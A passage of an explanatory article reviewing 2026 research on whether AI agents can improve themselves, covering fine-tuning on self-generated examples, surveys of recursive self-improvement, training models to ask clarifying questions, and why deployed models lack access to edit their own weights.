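Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples based on its own practice and scoring. Over 19 rounds, this training preserved a gain for a while in one game but preserved a loss in another. In a game about when to trust an opponent, the model started at 0, then scored above 0 in 18 of the 19 later tests, with an average of 8.7 and a best result of 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. It remained at zero in three other games and made only occasional or very small gains in the last two.

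The seven larger models' scores didn't improve more after periods in which they had judged their own moves well, even though misjudged moves would lead to bad training examples. The correlation was practically zero (−0.01). Depending on the game, the models agreed with the real scoring on whether a move had earned points in 50% to 88% of cases. Recognising a good move apparently isn't enough to find one in a new position.

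*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, defines self-improvement as a system obtaining and applying changes to its own weights or harness with little or no human input. In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They find no proof yet that such improvement reliably speeds up, and they name the quality of feedback, interactions between changes and independent testing as the main constraints. Their survey is an unreviewed preprint, but its conclusion matches the experiments above.

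### Why agents don't start on their own

None of these experiments gave an agent ordinary work, allowed it to improve itself without telling it to, and counted how often it began. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether models are unable to start unasked, nobody has trained them to, or developers don't give them the access they need.

Aspire provides the best evidence of inability. Its agents were told to improve and had access to weights and harnesses, so a lack of permission or prompting can't explain their poor results. They failed at choosing suitable data and at judging whether they had improved. This doesn't show that better or differently trained models would fail too. *Astar* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI increasingly handles the programming, training and testing of industrial AI systems, while senior experts still propose most of what to try next. That could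 be because models can't do this part, or because companies don't trust them with it.

Lack of training better explains failures to notice gaps and ask about them. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on 120 tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions on 30 new tasks and solved more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than a few facts about one field.

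Most training and testing does not reward models for behaving this way. Trinh and colleagues note that common benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result, so a model that makes a lucky guess scores as well as one that asks a careful question. Rewarding an agent for finishing its current task also gives it little incentive to spend time on a skill that would help only with later tasks. Earlier experiments showed that models can learn to assess their own abilities and to propose tasks that expose weaknesses, but no one has yet shown that training produces an agent that carries out all the steps unprompted.

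Released models don't change their weights because they lack the access to do so. Developers have reasons besides cost and forgetting to withhold that access. According to Transformer, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it learned from every conversation. But most personal agents can write notes and skill files at any time, and Xue and colleagues found that they often didn't save a procedure that had worked. More access would not fix that, though it could help with skills that can't be put into words. Fan and colleagues let a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights, and it improved itself in a few sessions, although people had told it to try and had shown it where it was failing.
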